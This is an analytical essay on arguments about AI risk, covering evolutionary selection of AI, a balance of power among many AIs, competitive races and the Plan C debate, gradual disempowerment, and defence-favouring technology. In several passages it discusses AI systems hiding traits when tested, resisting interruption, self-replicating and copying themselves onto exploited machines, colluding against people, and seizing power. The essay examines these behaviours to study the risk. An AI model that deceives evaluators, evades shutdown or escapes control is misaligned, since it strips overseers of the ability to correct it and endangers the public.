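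Air travel also has features that AI may lack. Passengers have a strong reason to care about safety because their own lives are at risk. Crashes are public, and each one kills few enough people that the industry survives to learn from it. An AI catastrophe could fall mainly on people who never bought the product. Lawsuits would be impossible if it killed everyone, and even if it didn't, the company responsible could not pay victims more than it owns.

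Buyers can also reward only what they can see. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* questions whether methods that companies develop to make a product sell are suited to preventing catastrophe. Customers soon notice when an assistant is rude or careless. But if a system fails badly once in 10,000 tasks, a customer who tries it on 1,000 has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure, so competition can still favor the system.

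### Hendrycks's argument and the replies

Hendrycks starts from the same theory as the e/acc founders but reaches the opposite conclusion. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some leave more copies than others. AI systems meet all three because there are many of them, developers build new ones from old ones, and the more useful ones spread. Hendrycks also cites Fisher's theorem, but he sees fast adaptation as part of the danger.

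His second premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, by which he means behaviour that helps something spread at the expense of others. This behaviour need not be intentional. Lions that kill the cubs of rival males leave more cubs of their own, so the behaviour persists. He imagines one company telling its AI agents never to break the law and another telling its agents never to get caught. The second company's agents have more options and will sometimes make more money. An agent that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful, and one that has become hard to switch off will tend to last longer. Rivals copy whatever works, and companies that hold back lose business.

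Hendrycks argues that this has already begun. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, whereas modern neural networks learn in ways that even their makers do not fully understand. Developers accepted the change because the networks perform better. This is good evidence that competition can lead developers to give up transparency, but not that the newer systems are more selfish. Hendrycks grants that companies also have economic reasons to make AI safe, though he thinks the demand for performance has outweighed them. His remedies include giving AI agents better motives, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

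Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions are broad enough to cover the breeding of cocker spaniels, but the lions come from blind selection, in which nobody chooses which animals reproduce. Showing that AI meets Lewontin's conditions therefore doesn't show that it will turn out like the lions. They add that companies borrow ideas from one another and redesign products in large leaps, so AI develops more like other technologies than like a species.

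The distinction considerably weakens Hendrycks's argument, because it shows that competition alone does not guarantee selfish AI. It gives less reason to think AI will be harmless. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, warned about "evolvable AI". They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They doubt that the breeders will stay in charge. Farmers can breed cattle for milk without making them better at outwitting people, but AI developers select for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals.

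In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that people have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and the programs are no harder to control. The example shows that skill can grow without any wish to escape. But a chess program acts only on a chessboard, so it is a poor guide to systems that can write code and use the internet.

Müller and his colleagues also object that many people besides the developer shape what spreads. A company may select for obedience, but then a social media platform selects for whatever holds attention and a criminal selects for skill at attack. Boudry replies that these are still human breeders pursuing human purposes, like the tobacco companies that designed cigarettes to be addictive. This is a fair answer to the claim that AI is evolving blindly, but it doesn't support the optimistic claim that markets select AI whose effects are good, since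 cigarettes sold well for generations despite the harm they did.

The most difficult question is whether people who select AI systems can tell what they are selecting. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and his colleagues point out that people will judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged by appearances for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But breeding without this knowledge sometimes went wrong, and he and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

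Unlike a potato, an AI might also be able to tell when it is being tested. If it understands how people choose between systems, it might hide a trait that would count against it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this explanation is circular, because an AI that deceives people to protect itself must already be selfish. They are right that deception cannot explain where selfishness first came from. But training might produce some selfishness by accident, and if the AI then hid it well, selection by people would fail to remove it.

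Everyone in this exchange agrees that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves and competed for computing power outside human control. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting and have made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. These abilities did not evolve, but they make uncontrolled evolution possible. The point at which a system becomes able to evolve may be hard to police, and Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a measurable test for it.

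Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or deliberate release. He accepts that it would be hard to eradicate, since imperfect attempts at control favour the copies that best evade them, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he expects a long contest, like that between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which obedient AI systems help to hunt the feral ones. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He makes an exception for an AI that improves itself too fast for anyone to respond, though he considers this very implausible. How long people have to respond depends on how quickly AI advances. Experiments with competing agents can test other parts of the dispute.

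The optimists and pessimists make surprisingly similar recommendations. Müller and his colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralized and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry thinks they exaggerate the danger but supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. His optimism depends on people continuing to decide which systems make copies, just as dogs became friendly because people controlled which ones had puppies. The e/acc founders want to let the whole system adapt by itself, so they cannot easily use his argument.

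### If AI did not evolve, can it have drives?

Andreessen has a simpler reason for calm, which is that AI did not evolve to want anything. His 2023 essay says that AI, unlike animals, is not a living being "primed by billions of years of evolution" to fight for survival (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). In June 2023 he said that AI doesn't want anything and has no goals (Shin, 2023). On this view, people want to live and to dominate others because they descend from ancestors who competed, as AI does not.

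This seems to contradict the selection premise. If evolution produces dangerous drives, and AI lacks them because it did not evolve, then letting AI evolve in a market seems unwise. And if market competition is a kind of evolution, AI has begun to evolve, contrary to what Andreessen says.

The distinction between breeding and blind selection can reconcile the two claims. Buyers and developers can make AI systems more useful by choosing among them, without the systems ever having to compete for survival. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that whole systems do not face pressure to survive. On this view, Andreessen can consistently hold both claims as long as people control the copying of AI systems. If the systems begin to copy themselves and compete, he would lose both reasons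 for optimism.

Andreessen's argument is much harder to combine with the physics in the *Notes*. The founders say that intelligence arose because it helps living things acquire resources, and that the universe favours whatever does this best. If AI is the next stage of that process, the AI systems that come to dominate should be very good at acquiring resources, yet Andreessen says people have no reason to fear them.

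His argument also assumes that only evolution can give something goals. Buterin argues that a very wide range of goals would lead a superintelligence to protect itself and gather resources. This argument, known as instrumental convergence, does not depend on evolution. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's slogan for it is that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. Boudry thinks it confuses an animal's goals, which come from lasting drives present in every situation, with a program's goal, which is a narrow target that applies only while it does a task. He says a language model left alone would sit idle forever.

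But people do not leave these models alone. One reader replied beneath Boudry's essay that AI agents already pursue goals over longer and longer periods. An agent with no inborn fear of death might still resist interruption during a long task because it would be unable to finish. Boudry also says that when language models appear to deceive people, they are imitating human text. That may well be so, but evolution shaped the people who wrote that text, and an agent that imitates a thief can still empty a bank account it controls.

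Andreessen's argument therefore rules out the assumption that any intelligent machine must crave power as an ambitious person does. But it doesn't establish that an AI will never behave as though it had harmful goals, and that behaviour could harm people whether or not the AI really had such goals.

### When replacement does not count as a loss

The founders of e/acc have no particular allegiance to biological life, so they can also see less risk than people who predict the same events. The *Notes* compares a preference for the human form to the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. The founders argue that humans would never have appeared if every ancestral species had feared the species that descended from it.

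Suppose two people both think there is a 30% chance that machines will replace humanity against its will, and a further 5% chance that no intelligent life will survive. One counts both outcomes as catastrophes and puts the risk at 35%. The other values intelligence regardless of what it is made of, and so may count only the second outcome and report 5%. They disagree about what is worth preserving, which no experiment could settle.

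The second view is not absurd. Most people would accept that the future may contain minds unlike their own, and that some of those minds might live well. But the comparison with ancestral species shows only that humans benefited from earlier changes. It doesn't show that those changes were good for the species that died out, or that people alive now must give way to a successor because it is more capable.

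Hendrycks finds such views alarming and notes that some prominent technologists hold versions of them. The physicist Max Tegmark described the stance of Google's co-founder Larry Page as "digital utopianism", the belief that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Hendrycks argues that even someone who wants machines to fill the universe has little reason to hurry. Each year of delay might lose them a few galaxies, which is tiny compared with the risk of losing that whole future through a mistake.

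He also argues that free competition could be bad for the machines. Evolution has produced claws, toxins and armour through arms races that consume resources without necessarily leaving any species better off. Artificial minds that compete without restraint could end up in permanent conflict, and if they can suffer, they might suffer a great deal.

In the *Notes*, the founders say that nobody needs to fear "zombie" intelligences, successors that feel nothing, because conscious ones will have a thermodynamic and evolutionary advantage. They offer no evidence for this. England's bound does not involve consciousness, and in the Price equation consciousness spreads only if conscious systems leave more copies. If unconscious machines were equally clever and needed fewer resources, selection would favour them. The consciousness that the founders say they want to carry to the stars would then be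 lost, which would matter even to someone with no attachment to human bodies.

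## The theory that many AI systems keep one another in check

If market selection fails and an AI tries to seize power, other AI systems might stop it. This theory requires only that no system can overcome the rest, not that every system is safe. Effective accelerationists and many supporters of open-weight models rely on it. They usually add that it would be worse for one company or government to hold the only powerful AI.

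Buterin doubts the premise, but he described the theory fairly in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, where he called it "polytheistic AI". Every country would have its own AI, and perhaps every company and every person too. So many people would control these systems that nobody could take over the world. He said this would clearly be better than a single all-powerful AI under any political theory based on what humanity did before superintelligence.

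An AI that wanted to dominate would have to prepare, perhaps by breaking into data centres to run more copies of itself. People could easily miss this, but a rival AI of similar skill might notice, warn its owners and fix the weaknesses the first one needed to exploit. An AI that expected to fail might not try. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the blogger Decker (2026) similarly compares a dangerous AI to a cancer, which would have to evade the other AI agents monitoring it until it could cause a disaster, for example with biological weapons.

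Buterin agrees that concentrated control is a danger in itself. He told 80,000 Hours that the Russian authorities let a protest happen, use cameras and facial recognition to identify the protesters, and knock on their doors days or months later. He suggested that people who would trust their own government with the only superintelligence should imagine a randomly chosen major government having it instead. In *My techno-optimism* he wrote that dictators have always needed soldiers, who might refuse an order, and that an army of robots would remove that check.

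In the same interview, Buterin also set out the case for a single controller. If one organization runs the only dangerous AI and that AI goes wrong, someone can switch it off. With many such systems, several countries and companies may each believe that the winner will rule the world. Each will then hurry because it distrusts the others, so a balance among their systems has to last through the race that creates it.

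### What the balance needs

AI systems can keep one another in check only if they are of comparable strength. If strengths add up, two rivals can defeat a leader that is 1.4 times as strong as each of them, but it takes 65 to defeat one that is 64 times as strong. Even this overstates what the rivals can do together, since a roomful of weak chess players can't combine to play like a master. However, the rivals may only need to expose a plot early enough for people to cut the power.

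The systems also need different interests to keep one another in check. In his March 2026 talk *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin criticized a vision of the future in which enormous data centres are all copies of the same thing. A million copies of one model may act as one if a shared flaw leads them all to the same decision.

Finally, some of the strong systems must side with people. This condition depends on how much the systems vary. *My AI Opinions*, a list of estimates by the writer Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity, given companies' current safety efforts. Suppose ten developers each build such a system, and each has an independent 20% chance of building a hostile one. The chance that at least one is hostile is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But the chance that all ten are hostile is about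 one in ten million, and on average eight would be available to resist.

That calculation assumes that the developers make independent mistakes. If all ten use the same training method and it has a hidden flaw, they could all fail together, and the chance of ten hostile systems could be as high as 20%. Real developers are between these two extremes. They compete fiercely, but they also read the same research, hire from one another and train on much of the same text. Although having many systems makes it more likely that something will go wrong somewhere, it makes a total failure less likely to the extent that the systems differ.

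### When a lead grows

Buterin mainly doubts that the AI systems would be comparable in strength. He told 80,000 Hours that exponential growth preserves the ratios of power, faster-than-exponential growth widens them, and a sudden leap could let one developer take everything.

Let x be the capability of an AI. Exponential growth means that x grows in proportion to its size:

dx/dt = kx, so x(t) = x(0) × e^(kt)

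If two systems grow exponentially at the same rate, k, the ratio between them never changes. A six-month lead puts one ahead of the other by a factor of about 1.4 if both double every year, and by a factor of 64 if both double every month. A lead of six months is realistic. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability.

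Both ratios could occur in the same race. Suppose capability doubles every year until an AI is good enough to take over much of the research, and every month after that. The leader reaches this threshold six months before its rival. In those six months the leader's capability doubles six times, so the ratio rises from 1.4 to 64. It then stays at 64 because both capabilities double every month.

But if the speed-up reaches both developers on the same day, perhaps because the leader sells access to its AI or somebody publishes the method, the ratio stays at 1.4 and the lead shrinks from six months to about two weeks. Whether a balance survives a burst of fast progress therefore depends partly on how quickly improvements spread. This is one of the better arguments for open-weight models, which spread improvements quickly. The argument is less reassuring if the leader's AI does excellent research,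 because the leader then has a strong reason to keep it private.

Growth can also be faster than exponential throughout. A simple example is

dx/dt = x², so x(t) = x(0) / (1 − x(0) × t)

Here a system that is twice as capable improves four times as fast. If one developer starts at 1.1 and the other at 1.0, their capabilities develop as follows:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
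| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

The race looks close for most of this period, and nearly all of the widening happens at the end. But the leader's advantage in time stays constant. The follower reaches a capability of 1.1 about 0.09 units of time after the leader, and it reaches 110 after the same delay. If the unit is a year, the delay is 33 days. Someone who tracked only this delay would not notice that the ratio of the two developers' capabilities had grown tenfold.

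The equation can't hold for long, because it makes the leader infinitely capable at about t = 0.91. A real developer would run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments well before that. If the leader stopped at 110, the follower would draw level 33 days later. The example therefore shows that the leader may have a very large advantage for a short time, not that it wins. The outcome depends on what an AI could do in 33 days. It might disable its rivals' computers, but it would struggle to build an industry.

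More generally, if dx/dt = x^p, the ratio widens when p is above 1 and narrows when p is below 1. With steady growth, where p is 0, starting values of 1.1 and 1.0 become 11.1 and 11.0 after ten units of time, so the lead hardly matters. This gives people a reason to trust the balance if they expect each improvement to be harder to find than the last, or if they think, like Verdon, that progress will level off until new kinds of computer arrive. Nobody knows the value of p for AI that improves AI. In *My AI Opinions* Alexander calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, and says progress could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical".

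In Buterin's worst case, somebody discovers nanotechnology, a way to get a hundred times as much computing power, or a much better algorithm, and immediately uses it to find the next improvements before anyone else. He doubted that competitors in such a race would stay close to each other. Even a developer half as capable as today's leader could win, because a hundredfold leap would make it 50 times as capable as that leader. A balance that looked secure one week might therefore be gone the next. The leap would upset the balance less if rivals could copy it within days, as they might copy an algorithm once they knew of it.

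### Rivals that make a deal

Even AI systems that remain equally strong might not protect people. Two evenly matched AIs would both lose a great deal by fighting, so they would have good reason to bargain. If people have little to offer either of them, the bargain may leave people out. The European powers of the late nineteenth century kept a rough balance among themselves while they divided up Africa, which is a warning that a balance of power may protect only those who are part of it. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) uses the nineteenth century to argue for sharing AI widely, because people outside Europe had to face industrialized opponents without industry of their own.

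AI systems might collude more easily than countries do. Copies of one model may have the same goals, and fast systems could agree on terms before people noticed they were talking. But collusion is also risky for the AIs, because any of them might betray the others to people for a reward. Alexander proposes that people exploit this risk by promising an untrustworthy AI that the future would include some copies of it if it did honest work on making AI safe, and warning it that otherwise its rivals would probably get their way and it would get nothing.

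This could work while people still control the computers, but only if the AI believes that people will keep their promise and people can tell honest work from a convincing fake. The threat also won't work if the rivals want the same things as the AI being threatened.

Conspiracies among people are also hard to organize, which is somewhat reassuring. Alexander considers whether a chief executive could secretly make a superintelligence loyal to himself, and points out that the executive would need help from alignment researchers and from security staff who ought to notice the change. He compares this to a hospital boss who asks doctors to kill his political enemies through medical errors. The comparison is persuasive as long as people do those jobs, but a company that had replaced its security staff with copies of one AI would have far fewer people who could refuse.

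### Losing ground without a takeover

The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could also lose control without any AI attacking them or conspiring with another. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. A balance among AI systems would not prevent this, and competition between them could speed it up.

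The same pressure is why Buterin expects societies run by machines to outperform those that keep people in charge. Suppose half of an economy consists of firms that wait for human approval and grow by 5% a year, while the other half let AI decide and grow by 10%. After 20 years the firms with people in charge make up 28% of the economy, and after 50 years about 9%. This can happen without anyone seizing power or any single AI being stronger than the others.

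This is why Buterin was so doubtful in *My techno-optimism* about a world with many superintelligences. Besides fearing that one of them would pull ahead, he doubted that people could keep giving them orders. He thought the arrangement in *Star Trek*, where human crews command very capable computers, couldn't last. He asked readers to imagine that they were legally the slaves of an eight-year-old child and could talk to the child for a long time, and he thought most of them could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free. In Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, which people often recommended to him as a good future with superintelligence, he found that the machines make the important decisions and the humans resemble pets.

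One reply is that people do not have to be useful to live well. Pensioners and shareholders live on work that others do, and a democracy could tax its machines and share the proceeds. This answers the worry about income better than the worry about control. Pensioners depend on courts and governments run by people who have a reason to protect them, because those people expect to grow old themselves. AI systems running the same institutions would not have that reason. Voters might still reserve certain decisions for people by law, but their country would fall behind unless others did the same.

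Buterin's own answer is that people should become more capable by merging with AI. Wiblin, his interviewer, thought this was a false hope because he expected a human brain to slow a superintelligence down, much as building an aircraft around a bird would slow the aircraft down. Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, whereas much of human intelligence evolved for politics, deception and complicated social life. He added that developers already build AI around humans, in a sense, by training it on vast amounts of human writing and video.

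That is a reasonable argument that people would have something to contribute at first, but Buterin accepted that competition might later remove even this advantage. He mentioned the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, about a society of uploaded human minds, and feared that in such a world only minds that became less and less conscious could keep running. Merging would then only delay the problem.

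### The exchange over Plan C

Someone who expects the balance to fail could try to make sure the right developer wins. Alexander defended a version of this in the autumn of 2026, arguing against a strategy he called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him describing SURA as the view that safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them, and that their worried employees should resign.

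Alexander would prefer an agreed worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it probably won't happen. In *My AI Opinions* he put the chance of a well-designed pause at only 15% even if the United States decided that it wanted one and opened talks with China. He therefore wants to preserve Plan C, which Buterin summarizes in four steps:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously race to get as far ahead of the others as they can.
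2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They use the time to make one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

A lead is valuable on this plan because safety work takes time. Alexander estimates that a very good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work would lower the chance of doom by 20 percentage points, compared with a mediocre team in a hurry. Decker argues on economic grounds that only a company with a lead and some market power can afford to monitor its training closely or delay when something looks wrong. The start-up Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, though Decker says the views are independent. If the leaders stopped now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

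This case is strongest if the lead is long. Alexander's 20 points are for a team with a lead of years, and a six-month lead would probably help much less.

Other people worry more about who would have AI as strong as the leader's. After a warning about advances in cryptography, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #197* that new AI abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, says that Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights and that such models are a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression of its own people. In his view, the theory overlooks the possibility that some of the powers keeping others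 in check may be tyrannies.

Buterin's reply begins with an idea from one of Alexander's own essays, that reasoned argument is an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for everyone. Buterin considers Plan C the opposite of this ideal, because a head start in AI would help a company that was wrong about its own virtue as much as one that was right. He thinks the plan is much the same as the openly domineering version, in which one side builds the dangerous technology first because it is sure it is the good side.

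He also expects safety-minded laboratories to distrust one another if several follow the plan. According to EconoTimes, each could see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, and would then have a reason to keep secrets and trust fewer people. The plan also assumes that a powerful system can be aligned and that the front-runner can stay in control of it under pressure. Even if both are true, Buterin says, people in other countries would have no enforceable claim to the gains.

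Alexander answered that he had repeatedly ranked a mutual pause first and a pause among the safest companies second. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree, but he rejected unilateral surrender if bargaining failed. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that he opposes war but would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms, and that he would like a world without nuclear weapons but would not ask one country to disarm while its enemies kept theirs.

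Pace thinks these comparisons miss the danger of the weapon itself. In one of Pace's alternative comparisons, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. A government that had stopped the cartels would be very unlikely to reward the militia. In another comparison, any use of more than 100 nuclear weapons kills everyone, whoever fires them.

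The two sets of analogies differ mainly in what they assume about how much safer the better side's AI would be and how much the race itself adds to the danger. Suppose a careful company's AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one's 40%, and that the careful company has a 70% chance of winning if it races. The total risk is then 26% if it races and 40% if it drops out. But if its racing makes everyone hurry and adds 15 percentage points to both companies' risks, the total is 41%, and dropping out would be safer. Alexander and Pace could agree on every principle and still disagree about how much the company's racing adds to the risk.

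AI companies also have options between racing and surrender. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company pause its work on new capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else pauses. Under the growth models, a trial pause would reduce the leader's advantage least while progress is still fairly slow. Giving up three months of a six-month lead would cut a company's advantage from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.2 if capability doubled every year, but from 64 to 8 if it doubled every month.

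Buterin would rather make a decisive lead unnecessary. According to EconoTimes, he argues that publicly available weights reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people access to defensive tools. He sympathizes with open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", in which several jurisdictions each hold part of a model's weights so that no single organization has the complete set. If three countries each held a third, none could run the model without the other two.

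Open weights disperse power by giving everyone the whole model, and split weights do so by giving it to no one. Open release makes a monopoly harder, and it suits a model whose worst misuse other people could survive. It would be reckless for a model that could destroy the world in the wrong hands, where splitting the weights at least prevents any one owner from using the model alone. Split weights would not help if the three countries agreed to misuse the model together, or if the model persuaded them to release it.

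Buterin claims only medium confidence in his essay, and he has not withdrawn his doubt that superintelligent systems would stay in balance. His case against Plan C is that a company's lead would be worse, even if the balance isn't safe. The company would have to be right about its AI and about itself, and nobody outside could correct it if it were wrong.

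## The theory that technology can favour defence over attack

In *d/acc* (2025), written a year after *My techno-optimism*, Buterin proposes technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge", because he would rather not have to guess which company or AI will prove trustworthy. The defence premise is that people can make protecting easier than attacking, and he adds the condition that the protection must not give more power to a central authority. He names castles as the kind of defence he doesn't want, because they protected the people inside but also helped medieval lords rule the people outside.

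### Mountains and steppes

Buterin claims that places that are easy to defend tend to develop freer institutions. His main example is Switzerland, which leaves much power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum. He partly credits its mountains for its survival in the Second World War, when Nazi Germany and its allies surrounded it. The peoples of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia, also kept their independence largely because of mountains. Peoples on the open Eurasian steppe lacked this protection and had to conquer others to avoid being conquered.

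When attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who may then come to rule them. Buterin found a second link between defence and freedom while advising Gitcoin Grants, which lets a crowd decide how to share out money for public projects. Some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom other participants considered harmful, so he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, an idea many people hated. He concluded that groups without a central authority are much better at rewarding what they like than at punishing what they don't. Good defences reduce the need to punish. For instance, a country that can make vaccines quickly has less reason to go after superspreaders.

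The theory is plausible, but Buterin chose the examples to fit it. Afghanistan's mountains have frustrated invaders without leading to a government like Switzerland's, and the sea protected Japan under the shoguns as well as parliamentary Britain. Easy defence can also protect a dictator from foreign armies, so it probably allows freedom more than it causes it.

### Four fields of defence

Buterin's first field is large-scale physical defence, where he focuses more on supplies than weapons. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation. He points to Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected after Russia invaded, and told 80,000 Hours that he would like a "Starlink of electricity", with independent solar power in every home and village. An attacker can black out a city by destroying a few power stations,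 but if 100,000 homes have their own panels and batteries, the attacker has to hit them one at a time, with missiles that cost far more than the panels. Small systems usually cost more per unit of electricity than a power station does, but their owners also benefit from them in peacetime. Starlink meets only half of Buterin's standard, because it is hard to knock out but a single company controls it.

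Buterin's most concrete proposal against disease is to clean indoor air. An infected person releases virus into a room's air, and others breathe it in until it clears. Buterin suggests that filters or ultraviolet light could cut the time an infectious particle stays in the room from about an hour to about a minute. An attacker has to pay to design a new virus only once, because the victims then spread it themselves. Clean air makes that spread much less effective, whichever virus it is. Defenders have to pay to equip millions of rooms that may never be attacked, although the same filters would also remove ordinary cold and flu viruses.

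In computer security, an attacker may need only one flaw, while the defender has to find them all. Buterin imagines AI tools that catch every flaw and are widely available to both attackers and defenders. Developers would run them before releasing a program, and attackers running the same tools afterwards would find nothing. One search by the developer would therefore protect every user. Old software would benefit more slowly, because somebody has to repair it and every owner has to install the repair. AI could also help developers prove mathematically that a program has certain properties.

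The fourth field is the defence of shared information, where people disagree about who the attacker is. Buterin's favourite example is Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts on X and vote on them. In simplified form, its algorithm treats each vote as

vote = user's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (user's polarity × note's polarity)

Friendliness is how readily a user approves of notes in general, and polarity places users and notes on a scale that is usually political. The algorithm looks for the values that best fit all the votes, and X shows the notes with high helpfulness. If only one side likes a note, the algorithm attributes its votes to polarity and its helpfulness stays low. A propagandist with a thousand accounts on one side therefore gains little without convincing accounts on the other side too.

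This makes manipulation harder, but checking a lie still takes longer than telling one. Buterin acknowledged complaints that some notes about the war in Gaza appeared a day late, after people had formed their opinions. There were also concerns that large numbers of pro-Russian accounts were getting notes about Ukraine taken down. Buterin suggested giving more weight to voters who anticipate the eventual consensus, which might make notes appear sooner. Of the four fields, this is where defence has the least obvious advantage.

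### When more effort helps the defender

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attack and defence. Scholars of war often express it as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1. But *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the ratio can change as both sides spend more.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall. An attacker can walk round half a wall, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much as half of one. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if it and Germany had both had twice the resources.

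They apply the same idea to software. Suppose a program has N flaws that nobody knows about. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of useful flaws is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If there are 10 flaws and both sides make the same effort, the results are:

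| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

Better tools on both sides help the attacker at first. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender, until there are no flaws left to exploit. This supports Buterin's hope for bug-free code, but it also means security could get worse first. It would worsen less if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws, because the defender would then miss fewer of those the attacker finds.

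The model assumes that no new flaws appear and that defenders fix what they find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cautions that the result helps only organizations that invest in defence. In the example, an attacker who finds eight flaws can use 1.6 of them against an equally active defender, and all eight against one who does nothing. A hospital that does not install updates is in much the same position as the second defender.

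Some kinds of attack may never reach the point where more effort by both sides helps the defender. Reaching it requires the defender to be able to cover every route at once, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship can do this against missiles. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target, and half of the missiles that get through hit the ship. The ship can then expect one hit from 10 missiles and ten hits from 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result can't be applied directly to one of Buterin's most important fields.

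A partial shift towards defence may not help either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when the balance is intermediate, because they then need expensive armies to deter each other and any war they fight is large. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that it hardly matters which side is ahead, because the goal is to push further towards defence. That is good advice for repairing software but riskier for rival armies, because a partial shift could leave them in the intermediate range.

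Defensive weapons can even make war more likely. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* gives the example of missile shields, which can be very destabilizing. A country that could shoot down every enemy missile could attack without fearing retaliation, so its enemies might strike before the shield was finished. The essay argues that peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation. The danger of destabilization is a good reason to be careful with military technology, but it applies less to air filters and solar panels, which threaten nobody. The essay also describes some defensive acceleration as very promising, especially in biotechnology.

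*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between attack and defence. The lack of a clear long-run trend in those deaths, despite centuries of new weapons, is therefore weak evidence that defence always catches up. Destroying a city with a nuclear weapon is far easier than protecting a city from one, yet nobody has used such a weapon in war since 1945, probably in part because of the fear of retaliation. That fear is less likely to deter someone who can release a virus anonymously.

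### An epidemic that dies out

Suppose each person who catches a new pathogen passes it to three others. People then clean the air indoors, wear masks, and stay at home when a quick test comes back positive. If each measure cuts transmission by 40%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the three work independently, each case leads to

3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.65

new cases. An outbreak that starts with 100 people infects about 65 more in the next round, then 42, then 27, and ends after roughly 280 cases in all. With no measures, the tenth round alone would contain almost six million. Two measures would bring the figure only to 1.08, and the outbreak would keep growing slowly.

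No single measure has to work very well, and nobody has to find out who released the pathogen or whether anyone did, which matters because, as Buterin notes, an artificial plague may be impossible to trace. The measures also make a large attack harder. If each case leads to three more, an attacker can start a pandemic by infecting a handful of people. If each case leads to only 0.65 more on average, an attacker who wants a million cases has to infect about 350,000 people directly.

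Buterin tells a similar story in *d/acc*, set in 2042. A new disease arrives that might have been five times worse than COVID if it had appeared twenty years earlier. Heavy air filtering has already slowed its spread, and about 60% of people put on a mask when a pocket air tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Each case then causes fewer than one new infection on average, and the disease is gone two months later.

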